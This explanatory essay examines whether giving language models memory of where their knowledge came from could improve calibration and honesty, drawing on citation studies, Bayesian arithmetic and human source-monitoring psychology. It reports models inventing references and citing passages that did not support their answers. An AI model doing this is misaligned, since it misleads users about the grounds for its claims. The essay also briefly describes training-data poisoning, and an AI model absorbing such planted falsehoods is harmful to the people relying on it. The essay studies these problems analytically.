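# Can giving language models source memory for their knowledge improve calibration and honesty?

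## What source memory is and why language models are trained without it

Source memory is the ability to remember where, when or from whom one learned something. The term comes from the psychology of human memory, which distinguishes remembering a fact from remembering how one learned it. Most people can recall many facts without remembering who taught them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are an extreme case because they learn a vast number of facts in training, usually without any labels for where those facts came from. Researchers have tried several ways to add these labels, hoping that models would then make up less and report their confidence more accurately.

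Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, reported a small example of the problem. They asked ChatGPT how homocysteine, an amino acid that accumulates in a rare inherited disorder, weakens bone. ChatGPT correctly answered that homocysteine inhibits the cells that build bone and makes the cells that break it down overactive, but it also wrongly proposed a link through vitamin K. When they asked it to explain the vitamin K link and provide references to check it, ChatGPT gave five references. None of the titles existed, and every ID number from PubMed, a database of medical papers, belonged to an unrelated article, such as a report on titanium staples in urological surgery.

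Language models give wrong sources for correct answers too, not only for mistaken claims like the one the physicians asked about, where there may have been nothing to cite. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions drawn from scientific papers and had it name the paper behind each answer. Its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but its citations scored 0.0 for precision. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4.1 also did the grading and a citation counted only if it matched the one paper the question came from, but the gap is still very large. Newer chatbots also invent references. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) collected references from three of them with web search switched off, and 28% of those references did not exist.

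### The terms

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without consulting a document. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The context is the text available to the model while it answers, including the user's question and any documents that a search has fetched. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly places information from training in the weights and information from the current input in the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it reads, but acknowledges that this division is somewhat oversimplified.

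This difference is large for sources. A document in the context can include its title and address, whereas a fact in the weights is separated from the document it came from, and to some degree that separation makes it useful. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge as stored information "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered". On that definition, a model that can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France, however the question is worded, has knowledge, while a model that can only reproduce one sentence about Paris has memorised it. A text's origin is distinct from its form, but both are circumstances of learning, and a model that generalises well discards many such circumstances, whereas source memory requires it to keep the origin.

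Provenance is the record of where a text or claim came from, such as its author, date, web address or document number. It is part of the data, whereas source memory is an ability of the model. A developer could therefore accurately record the provenance of every page in a training set and still produce a model that can't name any of those sources. A list of references is not the same as provenance either. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health information, distinguishes three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. ChatGPT's five references were to sources that do not exist.

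A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. "Unsupported" matters here, because it takes in the lucky guess.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, and resolution is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states 70% confidence in every answer. Model B states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% in the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but model A's confidence has no resolution, so it doesn't help someone decide which answers to double-check.

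Finally, honesty means asserting only what one has grounds to believe, with appropriate confidence, and not misreporting those grounds. A true statement with an invented reference fails this standard because its grounds are misreported. Applying the standard to a language model does not require settling whether the model has beliefs in the full sense. It is enough to compare the grounds the model cites with what its answer actually depended on.

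### How pretraining drops the source

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Developers gather text, much of it from Common Crawl, an open repository of web pages. They clean it, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and join the documents end to end. To keep the hardware busy they usually pack several documents into one training sequence, with only a special marker to show where one stops and the next begins. The model then works through the sequence, predicting each token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the weights to raise this sum:

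log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term rewards the model only for giving a high probability to the token that came next. If the text includes who wrote the document, when, or where it appeared, as a news article with a byline does, the model trains on those words like any others. Otherwise, that information isn't part of the calculation.

Packing several documents into one training sequence can make it even harder for a model to learn which document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, inserted an identifier into each document. In a packed sequence, the model could draw on neighbouring documents when processing an identifier, and it linked the identifier to the wrong facts. The problem was severe enough that they blocked the model from looking across document boundaries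 in all their experiments.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that many training collections already include a source label, the web address of each page, but standard training leaves it out. The model therefore treats a joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a biography of Tim Cook, the Apple executive, as equivalent samples, whereas a human reader would automatically adjust for the source. Gao and colleagues put the address in front of the text during training and found some benefit.

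Without such labels, a model can infer a text's origin only from its style and content. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes metadata as information, such as source and style, that a reader cannot directly observe in the document. Sometimes the text still makes its source clear. Huang and colleagues taught Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to write citations without any training that linked facts to documents. Its citation precision was 20.0 on one set of questions about Wikipedia articles and 0.6 on questions about scientific papers. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the Wikipedia test accepted any page that supported the claim. Huang and colleagues argue that the rest comes from the titles. Large models have memorised many Wikipedia titles, and since an article's title is usually just the name of its subject, a model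 can guess it from the question.

A model that gives a correct reference may only be guessing where such a fact would normally appear, without any record of where it learned the fact. This becomes clear when the guess is wrong. In one example, Huang and colleagues asked a model they had trained to cite sources when Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season ended. The model gave the right date, 19 May, but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which does not contain it. The date came from a document about intramural sports.

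Nothing in the training objective stops a model from guessing when it has no source. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that next-token prediction favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text, and that later training on human feedback can make this worse by penalising "I don't know". Made-up references can look very plausible. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) found that ChatGPT often cited a real journal, volume and year for an article that did not exist.

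A model's right answer is also a poor clue to whether it can name the source. *EconCausal* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, asked 19 models to name the research paper behind each of 68 findings without using search. Models with private weights got the title, an author and the journal all correct 22.7% of the time on average, compared with 0.6% for models with public weights. Naming the paper had no consistent link with correctly answering the question about its finding. This tells us less about memory than it first appears to, because a model can work out some economic effects by reasoning and may have absorbed a paper that it cannot name.

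### Where a source record could sit

If training discards the source, someone has to put it back somewhere, and there are four candidate places.

The most ambitious option is to store sources in the weights themselves. Developers would train the model to associate each fact with an identifier for its document, so that it could name the document from memory. Khalifa and colleagues call this intrinsic source citation and argue that it is more faithful than looking something up, because the citation and the knowledge both come from the weights. But the citation is also a product of the same next-token prediction that produced the titanium staples, which is a reason to check it carefully.

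An external index does not change the model. The developer keeps the training data in searchable form, and separate software identifies which documents contributed to a given output. This can greatly help an auditor or a sceptical user, but the model can't use the results while answering unless someone feeds them back in. The method also requires access to the training data.

Most existing products put source information in the context. A search fetches documents, each with its title or address, and the model cites them. Khalifa and colleagues note that this method does not guarantee that the model relied on the documents it was given, and that it does not cover knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

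An agent is a model that works through a long task with tools, and it may store notes to read later. A note can record whether a figure came from the user, a web page or the agent's own guesswork. If it records only the figure, the source is lost, as it is when a model is pretrained on web text, and the agent may later mistake its own guess for an established fact.

The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has headings that cover training data and external data but not an agent's notes. Its most useful distinction is between marking sources in advance and inferring them afterwards. Marking sources gives explicit, checkable answers, but developers must change how they prepare data or train. Inferring them works on existing models but yields only probabilities.

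### Having a record and using it

Suppose the record is there. It does not follow that the model will take any notice of it when judging a claim.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents labelled with web addresses that ranged from an encyclopedia to a fan fiction site. The prompt instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if unsure. When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the document's contents almost every time. Yet all of them could identify the better sources when asked separately. This gap was much smaller in models that reason at length before answering, which dated from the first half of 2025, and some of them had no gap. Even so, the experiment clearly shows that models can judge sources without using that judgment, since they could read the labels but mostly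 didn't use them when answering.

Researchers can sometimes decode information from a model's activations, but *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) stresses that patterns observed there need not affect the model's behaviour.

A visible citation is even weaker evidence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced a model's answer with a different value in every retrieved passage that contained it. If the model still gave the old answer, that answer must have come from memory. In the four larger models tested (3 to 14 billion parameters), between 89% and 100% of such answers still cited a passage, though it no longer contained that answer. These citations recorded neither where the answer came from nor what supported it. The counts are small, from 35 to 70 answers per model.

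In principle, a model could also use information about a source without being able to name the source. For example, it might give less credence to claims that appeared in its training data in the style of a conspiracy forum, yet be unable to name any page that made them. A test that only checks citations would miss this.

The case for source memory rests on three claims. One is that a model with source memory would hallucinate less, because it could hold back statements whose origin it can't trace. Whether that works depends on how complete its records of sources are. If the model has lost the source of nearly everything, true or false, a missing source is only weak evidence against any particular claim.

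Another claim is that a model with source memory would report its uncertainty better. It could be more confident in what it learned from a standard reference work than in what it learned from a single anonymous post, which should improve resolution in particular. But a model may already be less sure of things that its training text rarely mentions or contradicts itself about, so the source might add little new information.

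The remaining claim is that source memory would protect against poisoning, the planting of text in training data or retrieved material so that a model picks up a falsehood or a bad habit. If everything a model had learned about a subject traced back to one obscure website, it could discount all of it. This works only if the source label is accurate, and whoever plants the text may be able to forge the label too. The model must also act on the label. Most of the models in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test would have repeated an invented budget figure from a page openly marked as fan fiction, as long as no better document accompanied it.

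## How knowing a source should change confidence

All three claims rest on some arithmetic about how far to believe a source. Take a yes-or-no claim, and a learner that gives it probability p of being true before hearing anything. A source then reports that the claim is true. Suppose this source is right with probability r, whatever the truth happens to be. The report could have come about because the claim is true and the source got it right, which has probability pr, or because the claim is false and the source got it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The learner's new belief is the probability of a correct report as a share of the total:

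pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. With an even prior (p = 0.5), the revised probability is r, so a source that is right 90% of the time raises the learner's confidence to 0.9. The same source raises confidence in a far-fetched claim with a prior of 0.1 only to 0.5. A source with r = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so it leaves confidence unchanged.

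*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two well-known models of testimony, meaning what other people tell us. In Olsson's model, the learner updates their belief with this same formula, except that r is their average estimate of the source's reliability, since the true figure is usually unknown.

### Copies and independent reports

Several reports are easier to combine using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent report supporting the claim multiplies the odds by r / (1 − r), where r is the probability that the source is right. For a weak source with r = 0.6, that factor is 1.5, so five independent reports raise even odds to about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88. But if four of the five copied the other one, there is only one independent report, and the probability should be only 0.6.

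A learner that has lost the sources knows only that it has met the claim five times, so it can't tell whether the reports were independent or copied. If it began by thinking these equally likely, five matching reports should bring its confidence in the claim to only about 0.62. Copies always match, whereas five independent reports of this quality would all match only about 9% of the time, so complete agreement is a sign of copying. A confidence of 0.62 is nearly right for copies but much too low for independent reports. A learner that simply counts reports as if they were independent will be too confident when they are copies.

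Forgetting a source can also make the learner overconfident when a claim is repeated. Suppose the learner hears a claim from the r = 0.6 source, moves to 0.6 confidence and forgets where the claim came from. If the same source repeats the claim, the learner treats it as a new report and moves to 0.69, then to 0.77 after another repetition, although there is no new evidence. Repetition makes people more inclined to believe a statement, and it can sway language models too.

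The value of a second report depends on how likely it was to match the first if the claim is true, divided by how likely it was to match if the claim is false. A website that republishes everything, or a random 40% of what it sees, has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. If a website's editors check stories and republish 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, the ratio is 2, and seeing a story there should raise a reader's confidence in it from, say, 0.6 to 0.75.

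Philosophers disagree about how often an opinion that depends on another adds nothing. In *When experts disagree*, Coady criticises Alvin Goldman for relying on the principle that such opinions add nothing. Coady thinks the principle is not true in general and argues that its failure affects how we should treat rumours. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defends a version of the principle with the case of a student cheating in a logic exam. Two neighbours have written one answer and a third has written another, so the majority answer looks more likely to be right, until the student remembers seeing one of the two copy from the other. Jennifer Lackey had objected that a copier may still add something, for instance by double-checking the answer or by first making sure that the person they copied was good at logic. Barnett's proposal can allow for this, because it counts an opinion only to the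 extent that you could not have predicted it from the opinions you already had.

Barnett also gives an example that involves no copying. One person can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of others can tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When they disagree about a chicken, the millions don't outweigh the one, because anyone who knew one strut-watcher's conclusion could have predicted all the others'. A model trained on web pages therefore needs to remember more than each page's author. A thousand authors who independently consulted the same faulty dataset should count roughly as one source, and the model can only know this if it also knows where they got their information.

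### What sources add to calibration

The Brier score is a standard measure of how good a set of stated probabilities is. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The score is proper, meaning that nobody can expect to do better by stating a probability other than the one they believe.

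If we group the answers by stated confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers times the overall share of wrong ones, so changing stated confidence doesn't affect it.

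*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the split by comparing the original forecasts with two other sets. The first set replaces each group's confidence with the share of that group that was right. The second always gives the overall share that was right. Calibration error is how much better the first set scores than the original forecasts, and resolution is how much better it scores than the second.

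Suppose that half the claims a learner knows come from a handbook that is right 90% of the time, and half from a forum that is right 60% of the time. If the learner doesn't remember which source each claim came from, its best option is to give every claim 75% confidence. This is perfectly calibrated, since 75% of the claims are true. If it does remember, it can give handbook claims 90% and forum claims 60%, which is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better Brier score.

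| Questions about | Learner | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources equally | Without sources | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Both sources equally | With sources | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| The forum only | Without sources | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.2625 |
| The forum only | With sources | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

As long as the mix stays even, the entire gain is in resolution. This is useful when, for example, a user wants only answers that are at least 80% likely to be right. The learner with sources can answer from the handbook and decline the rest, while the learner without sources has to decline everything.

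The learner without sources becomes miscalibrated only when the mix of questions changes. If every question is about the forum's claims, its confidence is still 75%, but it is right 60% of the time. It was already overconfident about the forum and underconfident about the handbook, but the two errors cancelled out in an even mix. A researcher who measured only calibration, on questions that resembled the training data, could therefore miss a benefit from source memory.

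*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that being better informed also directly improves the resolution term for proper scores in general. The size of the improvement depends on how much the sources differ in accuracy. If the handbook were right 80% of the time and the forum 70%, the gain would be 0.0025, a ninth of the earlier figure.

### What the calculation takes for granted

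These gains are real only if the learner knows how reliable each source is, can detect copying between sources, and recalls the source correctly. Knowing the source must also add information that the learner's confidence doesn't already reflect.

Misremembering sources can quickly remove the benefit of source memory. Suppose the learner attributes one in five handbook claims to the forum, and one in five forum claims to the handbook. The claims it credits to the handbook are then right 84% of the time, and those it credits to the forum 66%. If it still assigns them 90% and 60% confidence, its Brier score is 0.183, and four-fifths of the benefit is lost. At one in four, the benefit is gone, and at higher error rates the learner would do better to ignore its source memory and assign 75% to every claim. It could correct for the errors by lowering its 90% and raising its 60%, but only if it knew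 how often they happened. A model that guesses at plausible references, as ChatGPT did when asked about homocysteine, could easily be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Reliability is also hard to estimate. For a pregnancy test, one can compare past results with who turned out to be pregnant. Merdes and colleagues are more interested in cases without such a record, where the learner has to judge a source by whether its reports fit what the learner already believes. In their opening example, a woman who believes vaccines don't cause autism sees an acquaintance on social media say that they do. She should trust the acquaintance less, and if she had thought the acquaintance very reliable, she should also become a little less sure of her own view.

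Judging a source by whether it agrees with what one already believes is sensible but circular. Suppose a learner is 90% sure of something and treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a new source. In Olsson's model, one report that agrees with the learner raises its estimate of the source's reliability from 0.5 to 0.63, though nobody has checked whether the report was true. A second agreeing report then raises the learner's confidence in its belief from 0.9 to 0.94. If the belief was false, the learner is now surer of it and trusts a bad source more. After simulating both models, Merdes and colleagues argue that neither solves this problem.

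They also point out that a learner that revises its trust after every report can end up with different beliefs depending on the order in which the reports arrived, which is hard to defend as rational. They think the only way to avoid this would be to remember every past report and redo the whole calculation whenever a new one arrived, which they consider unrealistic for actual agents. It would require very thorough source memory, though software with a searchable record of its reading is better able to attempt it than a person is.

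A learner can also benefit from a source without remembering it. If it sets its confidence to 0.9 when it reads a claim in the handbook and to 0.6 when it reads one in the forum, and stores only those numbers, it still gets the better Brier score of 0.165. But if someone later shows that the handbook is right only 60% of the time, the learner can't identify which beliefs it should now hold with less confidence. And when a new report arrives, it can't check whether it has already counted that report's source.

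### Forgotten evidence

Epistemologists have long argued about a person in this position, who still believes something but has forgotten why. Harman (1986), in *Change in View*, thought this was nothing to worry about. He argued against the "foundations theory", which requires people to keep track of their original justifications and give up any belief that lacks one. As Feldman (1989) summarises the objection in a review of the book, people generally can't remember their justifications and shouldn't try, since this would clutter their minds with information they don't need. Under the foundations theory, they would therefore have to give up most of what they believe. Harman proposed a "coherence theory" instead, in which people should give up a belief only if they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, says that on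 the coherence approach a belief's pedigree does not matter.

If Harman is right, a believer doesn't need source memory to be rational. But his argument also makes it rational to keep a belief after experimenters reveal that they made up the evidence for it, as people do in some psychology experiments. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) notes this consequence and tries to avoid it without going back to the foundations theory. It treats the debriefing as a positive reason to think one's grounds were bad, which even a coherence theorist must respect. Either way, people can respond to a retraction only if they connect it with the belief it undermines, and source memory provides that connection. The argument from clutter is also about human minds. Storing provenance on a disk takes few resources, although fitting it into a model's weights may take more.

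Feldman agreed that people needn't keep their original reasons for a belief but thought that they needed some reason. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he thought his belief was justified because he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. If he believed that it would be sunny for next Sunday's picnic, with no forecast and no such track record, that belief would be unjustified. Relying on a track record puts him close to the position of the learner that says 75% about everything. A track record can replace a forgotten source as a basis for calibrated confidence, but it can't separate the good beliefs from the bad ones within the same topic.

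Goldman used forgotten evidence to argue against internalism, the view that only a person's mental life determines whether their beliefs are justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the example of knowing that Fred is called Fred without remembering who said so. The belief seems justified, but the evidence for it is no longer in the person's mind. Earl Conee and Feldman reply that the person still has other evidence, because they have reason to think that their memory is fairly accurate and that they usually form beliefs for good reasons. Goldman responds that this would equally justify someone who got the belief from a disreputable source and then forgot where it came from. Many philosophers share this worry, including Jackson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes as saying "garbage in, garbage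 out". Others, including Lackey, hold that someone who knows they are generally careful does have support for a belief whose origin they have forgotten.

Goldman's own solution is a form of preservationism, the view that a belief that was justified when it entered memory stays justified while memory retains it, unless there is reason to doubt it. On this view, the quality of the source matters a great deal, but the believer needn't remember the source. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* discusses at length an example from Thomas Kelly that supports giving the past this kind of role. Two diners each want to leave a 20% tip. One correctly works out $3.10 on a bill of $15.50. The other has a bill of $13.50 but miscalculates and also gets $3.10. Both then forget the bill, so their minds are now alike in every relevant way. Kelly thinks that only the diner who reasoned correctly is justified.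 *About Time (and Place and Memory)* rejects this and argues that only what is in the person's mind now directly matters. Egeland (2020), in *Against overconfidence*, would also replace preservationism with a view that requires the believer to have access to whatever justifies the belief.

The outcome of this argument hardly matters for calibration. The two diners are in the same state of mind, so they would state the same confidence, and a difference that exists only in their pasts can't improve anyone's Brier score. The outcome matters more for honesty, which requires a speaker to have grounds and not to misreport them. In *The justification of memory beliefs*, McGrath separates a belief's historical justification from the justification for continuing to hold it. Someone who has forgotten where they learned a fact may well have both, and can honestly state the fact with suitable confidence,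 though they can't honestly claim to have read it in the handbook.

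## Source monitoring in people and its effect on error and confidence

Unlike the learner with the handbook and the forum, which had a source label on every claim but sometimes misread it, people don't seem to store such labels. In the framework set out in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), memories contain no direct record of their source, so people have to infer it from what the memory is like. *Monitoring what is real* lists four kinds of feature that can serve as clues: context, such as time and place; sensory detail, such as colour or pitch; meaning and emotion; and traces of the person's own thinking.

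Beliefs seem to work the same way. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* describes people as storing most of their beliefs without recording where they came from, even though they consider how reliable a source is when deciding whether to believe it. If someone later asks where they learned something, they have to reconstruct the answer.

### One source judgement, step by step

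Suppose a woman recalls that a local bridge has closed, and a friend asks how she knows. Recalling the fact also brings back details of when she learned it, such as a voice and the smell of coffee, but no image. News she remembers with sound but no pictures probably came from radio rather than television, so she says she heard it on the radio. This can all happen in a moment, without conscious thought.

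If the answer matters or seems odd, she can check it by asking whether the radio was on that morning, whether a national station would cover a small bridge, and whether the voice could have been her neighbour's. *Memory of Fictional Information* describes source monitoring as including both automatic and deliberate processes. It also notes that identifying the source by either process doesn't always settle whether to believe the claim, because one source can mix fact and fiction, as an educational children's book with talking animals does.

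The value of a clue depends on the person's habits. Suppose 80% of the woman's memories of radio news lack pictures, and so do 20% of her memories of television news. The missing picture then favours radio by 4 to 1. But if she watches television news four times as often as she listens to radio news, a memory without a picture is equally likely to have come from either, and her quick answer will be right only half the time.

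Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye had earlier studied how people tell whether a memory came from the outside world or from their own minds, a narrower question they called reality monitoring. Memories of things people perceived contain, on average, more sensory and contextual detail than memories of things they imagined, which contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Johnson and Raye suggested that people either weigh these features or compare the memory with similar ones whose origin they know.

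Since the differences hold only on average, vivid imagination should cause mistakes. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993), a master's thesis on eyewitness memory, describes two experiments that support this. In 1979, Johnson, Raye and two colleagues showed people each picture two, five or eight times and had them imagine it two, five or eight times. When people later estimated how often they had seen each picture, those who were good at forming mental images found it harder to separate seeing from imagining. In 1988, Johnson, Foley and Leach asked people to imagine words in their own voice or in another speaker's. People were better at identifying the words the speaker had really said if they had imagined the others in their own voice.

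Source amnesia and cryptomnesia are two well-known failures that fit this account. In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but forgets where, when or how they learned it. In cryptomnesia, a person mistakes someone else's idea for their own, which can lead to unintentional plagiarism. An agent that mistakes its own old guess for an established fact makes the opposite error to cryptomnesia.

### Remembering a source and guessing it

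People also infer sources from what they know about the world. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This kind of inference requires no memory of reading the statement, and it works well for typical statements but badly for surprising ones.

Psychologists therefore use mathematical models to separate remembering from guessing. In a simple version, a person who recognises a statement remembers its source with probability d. Otherwise they guess, and the guess is right with probability g. The chance of naming the right source is:

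d + (1 − d)g

Suppose a reader remembers which newspaper a statement came from 40% of the time and otherwise guesses from its political slant, which gives the right answer for 90% of typical statements and 10% of atypical ones. This reader will name the right newspaper for 94% of typical statements and 46% of atypical ones. A second reader with no source memory will score 90% and 10%, so the two look almost the same on typical statements. The model that credited a basketball date to the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen behaved like the second reader.

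*Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* reports wide agreement that people find it harder to remember a source than to recognise the item itself. Ageing and poor attention during learning impair source memory more than item memory. People also easily confuse sources that resemble each other.

### Asking eyewitnesses where they saw it

The best evidence that attending to sources reduces error comes from research on eyewitnesses. When people see an event and later read or hear a false detail about it, they often report having seen the detail, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In a 1978 experiment that Nuest describes, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign, then asked some of them a question that mentioned the wrong sign. When these people later chose between slides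 of the two signs, they picked the wrong one more often than people who had not been asked a misleading question.

Elizabeth Loftus thought the false detail had overwritten the original memory. If so, thinking about sources couldn't bring it back. McCloskey and Zaragoza tested this in 1985 by changing the choices on the memory test. People saw a hammer, some then read about a screwdriver, and everyone had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If reading about the screwdriver had erased the hammer, the misled people should have done worse than the others, but they didn't. The original memory may still suffer some damage, because Chandler later found an effect with this kind of test, using views of a lily pond that were harder to tell apart.

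In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson tested whether people were confusing their sources. Everyone looked at a picture and then read a text about it, and some people's text mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Some people were then asked only whether each item had been in the picture, while others were asked whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misleading text caused errors on the yes-or-no test but not on the source test. Both groups had seen and read the same things, so people must have had useful information about the source that the yes-or-no question didn't prompt them to use. Most of the models in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test had a similar problem.

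Lindsay and Johnson's second experiment tested two other possible explanations. People taking the yes-or-no test might have known that they had only read about an item and said yes anyway because they trusted the text, so the experiment asked them whether they remembered *seeing* each item. The instructions for the source test might also have warned people that some items appeared only in the text, so the experiment removed that warning. The result was the same.

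They tested people almost immediately, but real witnesses may testify years later. Nuest repeated the second experiment with a delay of one week, and the source test still prevented the misinformation effect. People with strong visual imagery remembered the picture better but were also more suggestible. They may have been more suggestible because they had pictured what they read, as Johnson and Raye's account would predict.

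A source test does not always stop misled people from claiming to remember seeing things that they only heard or read about. Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane found this in five experiments published in 1994. The error was more common when the false details came in questions about the event than when they came in a narrative, perhaps because answering the questions made people picture the scene again.

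Practice at recalling an event can also increase confusion about sources. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* found that an earlier memory test helped people tell sources apart when every item came from only one source, but increased confusion when some items came from several. This makes the results harder to apply widely, because people encounter most well-known facts in many places.

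Other measures can help before or after people accept the false detail. In four experiments with 570 people, reported in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (Tousignant, Hall and Loftus, 1986), those who naturally read the misleading account more slowly were more resistant to it. *Qualities of the unreal* (Schooler and colleagues, 1986) lists warnings and attribution to an unreliable source among the factors that weaken misinformation. Christiaansen and Ochalek found that a warning eliminated the effect even though it came 45 minutes after people had read the misleading account.

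### When a discredited message gains force

The sleeper effect concerns what people believe, rather than what they think they saw as in the eyewitness experiments, and it involves a source that they knew from the start to be doubtful. During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with those of soldiers who hadn't. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it.

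Hovland's first explanation was that people forgot the untrustworthy source and remembered the message. But in later experiments, people could often still name the source when asked. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed in 1951 that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the message, so it no longer comes to mind when they think about the topic. Unlike source amnesia, this failure would not show up in a test where people only had to name the source.

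The sleeper effect has been "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988, *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*). Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets to find out when it occurs. They measured how much people's agreement with a message changed between an early test and a later one, in standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out scores are.

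| Group | Average change in agreement over time |
|---|---|
| Message from a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| Reason to distrust came after the message, and readers were able and motivated to think about it | +0.25 |

On average, then, a discredited message gained no more support over time than would have arisen with no message at all, though its support did not fade as a credible message's did. Support increased only when people had thought carefully about the arguments before learning that they should distrust them, and the increase was modest. Because 88% of the data sets came from university students, this result may not be typical of how people treat political advertising or gossip.

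Pratkanis and colleagues explained the pattern by proposing that the effects of the message and the warning fade at different speeds. Suppose the message raises agreement by 0.5 and the warning lowers it by 0.5, so agreement doesn't change at first. If a few weeks later the message still raises agreement by 0.3 but the warning lowers it by only 0.05, agreement has risen by 0.25. The warning's effect seems to last longer when the warning comes before the message.

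In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, people who had just read a message they had reason to distrust already agreed with it more than people who had read nothing, by 0.19 standard deviations. Forgetting can't explain why they didn't fully discount the message, because the information about its source was still fresh in their minds. Some of the effect may be reasonable, since a good argument can come from a bad source.

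If people have only lost the connection between the source and the message, a reminder should restore it. Kelman and Hovland tried this in 1953 by reminding some people of the untrustworthy source just before the later test. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the reminder and rose by 0.11 without it. The theory predicts this pattern, but the study was small, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

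### When repetition makes a claim seem true

Repetition alone can make a claim more believable. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first studies of this illusory truth effect, in which Hasher and colleagues had people rate the validity of statements, including false ones such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the same people rated more statements and gave higher ratings to those they had seen before, whether true or false.

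*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, though the size of the effect varied a great deal between studies. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions.

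The leading explanation for why people believe repeated statements more is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This is generally reasonable, since people who read reliable newspapers meet true claims more often than false ones. Another explanation is that people recognise a statement, forget where they saw or heard it, and attribute it to an independent source. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* (2023) reports evidence for both explanations. Its own finding is that eyewitnesses are no more suggestible when they hear misinformation from several sources than when they hear it equally often from one.

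Knowing a claim's source helps people judge the claim later only if they remember the source. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, describe an experiment by Law in which people read marketing claims from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, they judged the same claims mixed with new ones, all without sources. They rated the claims from trustworthy sources as more likely to be true, but only if they remembered the source. When they had forgotten it, they rated even the claims from untrustworthy sources as more likely to be true than the new ones.

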